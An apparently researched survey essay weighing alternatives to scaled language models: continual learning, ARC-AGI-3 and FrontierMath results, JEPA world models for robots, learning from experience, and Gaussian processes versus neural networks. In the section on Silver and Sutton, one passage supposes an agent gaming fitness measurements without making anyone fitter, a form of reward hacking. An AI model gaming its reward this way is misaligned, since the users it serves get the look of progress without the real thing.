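Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q-network learn the Atari game Breakout. The Q-network improves over a million rounds by updating its own weights, and the transformer trains to predict its moves. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and let it play on alone. To keep improving as the Q-network would, the transformer has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could do this, because one of those programs is the Q-network together with its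 update rule, but a transformer can choose only among functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. In practice, Byrnes says, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps. A model that imitates people can therefore copy what they know today, but not the process by which someone spends years building a new field.

He proposes removing linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training data, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Nobody has run this experiment. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He argues that eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and that the model would have to work up through all these ideas again for each token, within a limited number of layers.

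A reader who replied to Byrnes thinks the model could get round this by writing notes. Each token it writes carries a result from its last layers back to its first, so a long chain of reasoning can involve far more steps than the network has layers. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that it absorbs quickly. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook, and that the model is no better prepared to understand them. The reader concedes that current models are bad at this and that the method might be very inefficient, but doubts that automating AI research requires anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. Byrnes may be right if the stack of new ideas is large enough, and his own experiment would be a good way to find out how large it would have to be.

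Developers could also stop freezing the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this kind of learning may be closer than people commonly assume. Another reader of Byrnes's post points to Doc-to-LoRA, published by Sakana AI in February 2026, in which a second network immediately turns a document into a small set of extra weights for the language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means learning that can keep building new concepts on earlier ones.

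His argument counts against the version of premise 4 in which imitation and a long context are enough. But he doesn't claim that language models can't reach superintelligence, and he leaves open whether someone could build a system that gathers its own data and keeps training on it.

### Unfamiliar games

Sublime goes further and blames deep neural networks themselves. He expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, to have common sense, and to remember earlier problems well enough not to repeat its mistakes. One of his main examples is AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II from 65,000 human games and then from playing itself. It beat top players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players can cope with a new map. In some matches it also played erratically because it couldn't determine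 whether it was winning.

AlphaStar was brittle, but it had trained only on StarCraft, so narrow training could explain its failure just as well as a limit of neural networks could. A fairer test would give a very broadly trained model games it has never seen.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test from ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize therefore tries to measure how a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. The first two versions of the test used static puzzles. In the third, the system plays small turn-based games without instructions, and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median among the people who completed it, out of about 500 members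 of the public.

People can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean each person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score of any leading model at the March launch was 0.5%. In July, ARC Prize measured about 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that runs the games and controls what the model sees.

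| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter lets a model use its provider's context management, so Astra keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI had identified two problems with the standard harness when it ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score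 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes the two harnesses. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The right comparison between the models is on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. For comparing Astra with people, the adapter seems fairer, because human players can remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

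With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. The result is hard to reconcile with the draft's claim that neither scale nor reinforcement learning can fix the gaps in deep learning, or with its view of learning from context as mere pattern-matching. It also makes the AlphaStar example much weaker. A network with frozen weights can now learn a small unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person needs, though only after a vast amount of training.

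ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are closed-ended and deterministic, unlike real life. Each game also involves only a handful of rules, far less to learn than the tower of concepts in Byrnes's thought experiment. And although ARC Prize withholds the games used for the main score, a developer could still train a model on similar ones, which is the practice Sutskever suspects.

### Mathematics with known answers

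FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original math problems with answers that a program can check, tests depth in a single subject. Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4's 50 problems when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

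The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, then issued *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a corrected set of 43 problems. But the corrections can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would be a score of less than 9% on the rest.

The FrontierMath score shows that networks trained to predict text can solve very hard mathematics problems. It has less bearing on Byrnes's complaint that language models haven't come up with useful new conceptual frames in mathematics, because in FrontierMath other people choose the questions and already know the answers.

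### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work in which neither is true. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and time on GPUs. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

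The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. Nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

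The agents showed poor judgement. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those in the original research, and dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal would work, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent used even half its budget. The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

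Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software went wrong in nearly all the same ways, but Kirgis and colleagues did all of this work before Astra's release. They also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development needs open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on a fixed measure, which agents already do well.

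Still, the contrast with ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath is to be expected, because reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers and no program can check whether a paper has properly answered a research question. This limit may not be permanent, since developers could use AI reviewers' verdicts as a reward if the reviewers can tell good research from bad. The experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected any paper.

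### The "age of research"

In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now a return to the age of research with much bigger computers. He doesn't think a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Companies liked pre-training because it was a low-risk way to invest, he said, and as a result everyone started doing the same thing. He also thinks showing that a new idea works takes much less computation than building the best system. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

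Sutskever has a financial interest in this view, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion by promising to do something different. He says he has opinions about how people learn so efficiently but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether he has found the missing principle.

The results since then don't show that Sutskever was wrong, because none of them isolates the effect of scale. His doubt was about using the same recipe on a larger scale, and OpenAI has also changed the recipe. It attributes Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment as well as to large-scale effort. Astra is some evidence against the view that progress would stall without a new kind of learner. Some of the gains needed neither scale nor a new theory of learning. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games after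 its engineers let it retain its earlier reasoning.

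## World models and learning from experience

Two of the best-known alternatives to scaling language models still use neural networks and gradient descent. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants networks to learn from video and other sensor data, and to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of words or pixels. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. If either proposal worked, it would count as a success for neural networks, but not necessarily for language models.

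### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

LeCun accepts that language models write good code and will become more useful. But he told *Wired* that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He thinks real intelligence begins with action rather than words.

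His company, AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence), argues for avoiding generative prediction outside language because much of what a sensor records is unpredictable. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no network can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the differences between those frames don't matter. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where a network that predicts pixels has to try to predict the exact position of each blade.

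In 2022 LeCun proposed the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) as an alternative. An encoder network E turns what the system can see, x, into a list of numbers called an encoding. It also encodes the target y, which might be the hidden part of a video or the next frame. A second network, the predictor P, then tries to work out the target's encoding from the first one. Training minimises the gap between the two:

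loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The encoder is free to leave out the grass, because the loss only covers what the encoding keeps.

The encoder can also leave out everything. If E gives a list of zeros for every video and P always predicts zeros, the loss is zero but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. It can't happen to a network that predicts pixels, because that network can't change its target.

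*MA-JEPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of remedy. One is to treat the two encodings differently during training. In V-JEPA 2, the target comes from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's. The gradient doesn't pass through this copy, so each training step moves the prediction towards the target, not the reverse. This makes training unlikely to end in a constant encoding but doesn't rule it out, because a constant encoding would still have zero loss. French Tech Journal, which publishes a newsletter about AMI, describes JEPA training as "notoriously fragile".

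The other remedy is to penalise collapse directly. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses a penalty called SIGReg, which grows as the distribution of a batch of encodings differs more from a bell-shaped one with equal spread in all directions. It checks the spread along 1,024 random directions. A constant encoding has no spread along any of them, so it gets a large penalty. This makes the slow copy and the blocked gradient unnecessary.

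### Two robot arms and a cup

V-JEPA 2 is the best-documented test of whether such encodings are useful for acting. Assran and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on over a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current encoding and a proposed movement of the gripper, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the next encoding. The robot videos had no rewards or task labels, and some showed failures.

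To give the robot a task, a researcher shows it a picture of the desired result. The system then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T with the lowest cost:

cost = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; current state) − E(goal picture)‖₁.

It draws 800 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the ones that end closest to the goal. It then moves the distribution towards those and draws again, ten times in all. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

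Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that don't appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations, which they had fine-tuned on the full data set that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
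| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The gaps for the cup are too large to be luck, but the one for moving with the box could easily be. Oddly, the arm did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. That may also be chance, or it may be because the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures for pick-and-place, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, so people had done the long-range planning. The researchers had also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

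The comparison with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator, bears most on LeCun's argument. Assran and colleagues used Cosmos as the world model in one of the labs. It reached the target point in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, but never grasped the cup or picked up and placed either object. V-JEPA 2-AC also grasped the box in 20% of trials there, and did better on every other task. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, or about 150 times less computing time per candidate.

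This is decent evidence that predicting encodings reduces the computation needed for planning, but some of the difference probably comes from the networks' different sizes. Assran and colleagues also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so there had been little chance to tune it for the job. Each plan in this comparison was only one action long.

### Longer plans

Planning further ahead is hard because errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

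A bigger model helps with the errors. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, another Meta project, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error on held-out data followed a scaling law in training computation C,

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

where E is again a floor and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The exponent itself changes with C, so the curve bends even on a logarithmic plot. Models with lower error also planned better. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve tasks with objects in which the best first move doesn't bring the scene closer to the goal picture. That is about a sixtieth of the computation that went into Chinchilla, so there is plenty of room to go further. On real arms, RoboJEPA worked from a single goal picture,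 and success rose with model size. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often dropped the object.

JEPA is doing well by Sutton's standard, which is whether a method improves with more computation. The supply of robot data may become a problem sooner than the supply of text did, because someone has to operate a robot to produce the data.

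The other way to plan further ahead is to plan in bigger steps. H-JEPA does this by stacking several world models, each of which predicts further into the future than the one below. In *WARP-JEPA* (2026), an action at the bottom level is a block of five robot commands, and each higher level compresses two actions from the level below into one macro-action, represented by four numbers. The top level plans a sequence of up to 12 macro-actions towards the final goal. The first state it predicts along that plan becomes the subgoal for the next level down, which finds two steps that reach it. This repeats down to the bottom level, where the robot carries out ten commands before the whole stack plans again. With three levels, 12 macro-actions at the top cover 240 commands, which would take 48 actions at the bottom level.

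The search still takes a lot of computation. Each level starts with 25 to 800 random plans and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds of gradient descent. WARP-JEPA replaces these rounds with a network that proposes plans in a single pass.

### What AMI Labs has published

H-JEPA is probably the clearest result of AMI's research so far. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months as an ordinary startup might. For now, outsiders have to judge AMI mainly by its papers.

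All five H-JEPA authors, including LeCun, list AMI as their affiliation, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). The newsletter reports as H-JEPA's main result that, with three levels, success rose from 18% to 73% on Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. It also attributes RoboJEPA to AMI, but that paper credits Meta. Mahmoud Assran, one of RoboJEPA's senior authors, has since joined AMI.

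Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November preprint by LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku, not yet peer-reviewed, on a different weakness of world models. Suppose an unknown current pushes a boat off course, and we want to know where the boat would have ended up in the same current on another heading. The three researchers prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't determine this by itself, however much data it has.

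They use the observed outcome to infer what the model missed. In the simplest case, if the model predicted that the boat would go 10 metres north and it also drifted 3 metres east, the current accounts for the drift. Had the boat headed west instead, it would have gone 7 metres rather than 10. In four physics simulators, this kind of correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It required no retraining, but it works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions.

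In an October study, LeCun and Balestriero make the bolder claim that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. Even if they are right, a highly capable general system also has to draft contracts and debug software. The experiments with mazes, boats and robot arms don't test whether a good model of the physical world leads to those skills.

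### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, share Sutskever's worry that good human data is running out. They add that imitation is limited however much data there is, because new theorems and technologies aren't in anybody's data yet. But an agent that learns from its own actions produces new data, which improves as the agent does.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language, as its main example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs derived from human work and then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning, with a program checking each step. It reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

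They want four changes to today's agents. An agent should live in one long *stream* of experience that lasts for months or years, instead of starting afresh with every conversation. It should act on the world through sensors, software and machines as well as through chat. Its rewards should come from the effects of its actions. And it should plan by predicting those effects, using forms of reasoning that it may have discovered itself and that need not resemble human thought.

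The change to rewards matters most to Silver and Sutton's argument. Today a human expert may judge a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone bake the cake and report how it tasted. Both signals come from a person, but only the second can reward a recipe that sounds bad but tastes good. For a broad goal such as "improve my fitness", they suggest a network could combine measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward, and adjust the mix when the user is dissatisfied.

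An agent could still improve the measurements without making anyone fitter, which is another case of reward hacking. Silver and Sutton hope user feedback would gradually correct this, but they admit that this is not guaranteed.

Time is a harder limit. A proof checker returns results quickly, but a robot that needed one minute per attempt would take 190 years to make 100 million attempts. A thousand robots could do it in ten weeks, but drug trials take far longer per attempt. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience can't be rushed, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI that improves itself.

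They also propose that agents learn world models, use them to plan by predicting the effects of their own actions, and keep correcting them with new experience. This makes their proposal and LeCun's look like parts of one design.

### Goals and ground truth

Sutton's objections to language models go beyond the supply of data. In his lecture slides, he defines goals in terms of reward, and knowledge as the ability to predict experience. By these definitions, a network that only learns to predict text has no goal, because pre-training never rewards it for making anything happen. It also has no ground truth, because its training data records what people wrote, not what happened next. If engineers write that a bridge will hold and it then collapses, the network learns to repeat their claim, and training corrects it only if some later text mentions the collapse.

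This describes pre-training well, but not the models that companies now sell. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, the reward gave the model a goal, and running its code against tests gave it information about the world that no writer had supplied. Silver and Sutton don't dispute this, and they quote DeepSeek's paper approvingly as a sign that the shift to learning from experience may have begun.

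They would still say reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't go far enough. They count training towards answers determined by human experts as learning from human data, so an answer key in mathematics is a borderline case, while running code is a real experiment. The training episodes are also separate. A model attempts a problem, gets a score and moves on to another that somebody else chose, and it usually stops learning after release. So this kind of training partly answers Sutton's objection, for short tasks with clear results. The unsolved part is much the same as what Byrnes wants from continual learning.

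Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's reported seed funding at around $1 billion. That sum reflects investors' confidence but is not evidence that the method works outside games and proofs. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered closed problems with precise rewards but never managed to move on to open-ended ones.

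### Replacement or absorption

Learning from experience would replace language models only if an agent could start with random weights and learn everything, including language, from its own actions. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, but it could play millions of games against itself, each with a definite result. In an office or a laboratory, an agent with random weights would hardly ever do anything worth rewarding, which is also why R1-Zero needed a pre-trained model. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation, and they suggest that a planning agent could use a language model to choose actions or judge their results. Learning from experience therefore seems much more likely to be absorbed into language models than to replace them, and to some extent this has already happened.

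LeCun wants world models to replace language models, but some results from his own field support combining the two. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which processes video, to a language model, which answers questions about it. The combination got the best results among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. They also hope to link their robot planner to language models, because people would rather state a goal in words than photograph it.

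Researchers outside LeCun's camp also work on world models. IBM lists SIMA, Genie and Veo among Google DeepMind's programmes in this area. Veo generates video and Genie generates interactive scenes, and LeCun rejects this generative approach. World models could turn out to be essential even if a generative model outperforms JEPA. The best argument for JEPA is its speed, which matters a lot for a robot that has to compare thousands of possible movements, but less for a system that writes legal advice.

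Some of LeCun's objections to language models also look weaker now, or apply to his own designs. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a language model can work out what its actions will do, at least in small games with fixed rules. LeCun also objects that language models have no lasting memory and learn nothing new from use, but V-JEPA 2-AC ran with frozen weights in both labs, and each layer of RoboJEPA can look back only eight time steps.

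## Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes would replace neural networks with a different class of model, whereas LeCun, Silver and Sutton want to change what neural networks learn from. A Gaussian process attaches an error bar to every prediction. In the late 1990s, some researchers thought Gaussian processes might make neural networks unnecessary.

### A prediction from two points

A Gaussian process treats the value of an unknown function at each input as a random quantity. Before any data arrive, the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. The mean function gives the expected value at each input, and users often set it to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′.

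Once someone has observed a few values, Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution for every other one. With a zero mean function, the prediction at a new input x* has

mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

Here y lists the observed values, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of observed inputs, k* lists the kernel values between x* and each observed input, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

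Suppose the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), there is no noise, and we want to predict y at x = 1 after observing y = 1 at x = 0 and y = 0 at x = 2. The two observed inputs have a covariance of e⁻² = 0.135, and x = 1 has a covariance of e^(−1/2) = 0.607 with each of them. The formula gives each observation a weight of 0.607/1.135 = 0.534. The mean is 0.534 × 1 + 0.534 × 0 = 0.534, and the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.534 = 0.352, for a standard deviation of 0.59. At x = 5, far from both observations, the mean is almost exactly 0 and the variance is above 0.999, so the prediction is nearly the same as it was before the data.

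The main attraction of Gaussian processes is that they measure the uncertainty of their predictions. "Making a confident error is the worst thing you can do", Chris Williams, who co-wrote the standard textbook on the method, told WIRED for its February 2017 article *AI Is About to Learn More Like Humans*. Gaussian processes also work well with small data sets, because they average over all the functions that fit the data instead of choosing one.

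The error bars depend on the kernel, however. If we halve the distance over which values are correlated, by using exp(−2(x − x′)²), the mean at x = 1 falls to 0.135 and the variance rises to 0.963. Users usually choose between kernels by comparing the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that each kernel gave to the observed data in advance. *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) points out that this measure automatically balances fit against complexity. But both kernels have almost the same marginal likelihood on our two observations. With so little data, the uncertainty at x = 1 comes mostly from the user's assumptions, and it is well calibrated only if those assumptions are roughly right.

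### What a million points cost

The standard way to compute these formulas exactly takes on the order of n³ operations and n² memory for n data points. A million points need a table of 10¹² entries, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. The 10¹⁸ operations are modest by today's standards, less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the number used to train Chinchilla. The larger problem is how fast that number grows. Doubling the data multiplies the operations by eight, while a network of fixed size needs only twice as many for one pass through the data. A Gaussian process with one data point for each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would take almost 3 × 10³⁶ operations, over four trillion times Chinchilla's total.

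Approximations greatly reduce the computation that Gaussian processes need. Wilson and colleagues place a grid of reference points over the input space, calculate the kernel exactly between those points, and estimate it for the real data by interpolation. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of data points, and prediction time doesn't depend on the size of the data set. They applied the method to a data set with 2 million examples.

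A grid only works with few dimensions, though. One of Wilson and colleagues' data sets describes each example by 385 numbers, and a grid with ten positions along each dimension would have 10³⁸⁵ points. They avoided this problem by first using a neural network to reduce the input, to two numbers in most of their regression tests.

That network also addresses a limitation that faster arithmetic can't fix, which is that a fixed kernel learns no features. A standard kernel measures distance between raw inputs. Shifting a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values, so the kernel may rate the two pictures as less similar than pictures of two different animals on similar backgrounds. More data will fill in the gaps between examples but won't change this measure of similarity. The user can tune the kernel's width or choose a more elaborate formula, but neither lets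 the kernel learn features.

### Networks with infinitely many neurons

Some researchers expected Gaussian processes to replace neural networks. By the late 1990s, according to Wilson and colleagues, researchers were frustrated with the number of choices a neural network required and the lack of principles for making them. Radford Neal had also shown that, with suitable priors on its weights, a neural network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity.

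If we draw all the weights of the network that produced the sine wave, Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢθ + cᵢ), at random from normal distributions instead of training them, its output at any θ is a sum of 30 independent random contributions. As we add hidden neurons, shrinking the outer weights aᵢ to keep the sum from growing without limit, the output approaches a normal distribution by the central limit theorem. The outputs at any set of inputs also approach a joint normal distribution, so in the limit the random function is a Gaussian process. Its kernel depends on the type of neuron and the distribution of the weights. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived the kernel for two types of neuron and remarked that infinite networks may, paradoxically, be easier to compute with than finite ones.

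MacKay (1997) explained how to run Gaussian processes with finite computing resources, but also asked whether the field had "thrown the baby out with the bathwater" by replacing neural networks with them. People had valued networks for discovering useful representations of data, while Gaussian processes with the popular kernels mostly just smoothed the data. In Neal's limit of infinitely many hidden neurons, each neuron contributes a vanishing share of the output, so none of them can matter as a feature detector.

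Neal's result concerns networks with random weights. Twenty years later, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a similar result for training by gradient descent. When a network takes a small step to correct its error on one example x, its output on another example x′ changes too, by an amount proportional to

Θ(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂wₚ × ∂f(x′)/∂wₚ, summed over all the weights wₚ.

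The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two examples are by comparing the slopes of the current network's output with respect to its weights. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training because these slopes depend on the weights.

A simple example shows why the kernel changes less during training in a wider network. Suppose a network with two weights computes f(x) = abx and starts from a = b = 1. The slopes with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, which is initially 2xx′. If the training data fit f(x) = 4x, training ends at a = b = 2 and the kernel has grown to 8xx′. If the network instead has n pairs of weights with random starting values, and f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢx, each weight needs to move by only about 1/√n to produce the same change in f, because the effects of these small moves add up. With a million pairs, each weight moves by roughly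 a thousandth, and the kernel barely changes.

Jacot and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, the kernel approaches a fixed formula as the layers become infinitely wide and stays constant throughout training. With a squared-error loss, training such a network amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. The result advanced the theory by describing exactly how a deep network trains. It also revived MacKay's worry, because a network with a constant kernel doesn't learn features in the usual sense. Jacot and colleagues note that the lower layers still contribute through many tiny changes that add up.

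*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists several conditions the proof needs: extra scaling factors, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time, and weights that stay close to their starting values. Real networks violate all of these to some extent, and only experiments can show how much these violations matter.

### Finite networks against their kernels

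In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran the most careful comparison, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They tested one fully connected network and two convolutional ones, along with Neal's kind of kernel and the tangent kernel for each. Neal's kind usually did better than the tangent kernel, although it corresponds to training only the last layer.

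The table shows the share of test images each method classified correctly, using the better variant of each. The networks and kernels all used squared error. "Augmented" means the training data also included shifted and mirrored copies of its images.

| Type of network | Kernel | Network | Kernel, augmented | Network, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 59.7% | 55.9% | 62.4% | 69.4% |
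| Convolutional, flattened before the output | 69.8% | 77.5% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, averaged over positions | 83.5% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

Without augmentation, the infinite version of the fully connected network beats the finite one. Much of this advantage seems to come from averaging over random starting weights, which partly determine a single network's errors. An ensemble of 64 fully connected networks roughly matched the kernel. In the middle row, the network's lead depends on how it was trained. With a small learning rate and no other refinements, it reached only 60.7%, against about 67% for the kernel. It overtook the kernel when Lee and colleagues added weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, and stopped training early. Weight decay and large learning rates also move a network away from its kernel, so networks gain from leaving the regime that the theory describes.

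With augmented data, the networks do better in every row of the table. The two obstacles reinforce each other here, because the network can train on the extra pictures directly, while the kernel method's computation grows with the cube of the number of pictures. Lee and colleagues therefore had to fit separate predictors to separate batches and average them. Even without augmentation, computing the kernel for the averaged convolutional network typically took around 1,200 GPU-hours, since it compares every pixel position in every picture with every position in every other.

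This 2020 comparison used small networks and small pictures, and the gaps in the bottom row are narrow, so CIFAR-10 alone doesn't show that kernels are hopeless. But the networks mostly did better even though the comparison favored the kernels, with a data set small enough for exact inference and architectures designed by people working on networks.

### Kernels that learn features

One reply to MacKay is to let a network supply the features. In a deep kernel, a network g with weights w transforms the inputs before an ordinary kernel compares them:

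k(x, x′) becomes k(g(x, w), g(x′, w)).

Wilson and colleagues train the network's weights and the kernel's settings together, using backpropagation to maximise the marginal likelihood. On a data set of 53,500 CT scan slices, the standard fixed kernel had a typical error of 7.13, a more flexible kernel 0.59, a plain neural network 0.41, and the best deep kernel 0.34. The plain neural network therefore achieved most of the improvement without a Gaussian process. On two of the smaller data sets, however, a well-chosen kernel with no network beat every other method.

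*Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016) extended the method to classification and described kernels and deep learning as complementary. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) drops the ordinary kernel and multiplies the network's features together directly. This gives up some flexibility, but the most computationally demanding step then involves an m × m table instead of an n × n one, where m is the number of features. In both designs the network learns the features, so success for deep kernels would also be success for neural networks.

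Recursive feature machines are a more independent reply, because they learn features without a network or backpropagation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced them in a 2022 preprint and published the journal version in 2024. The kernel contains a matrix M that stretches or shrinks directions in the input space:

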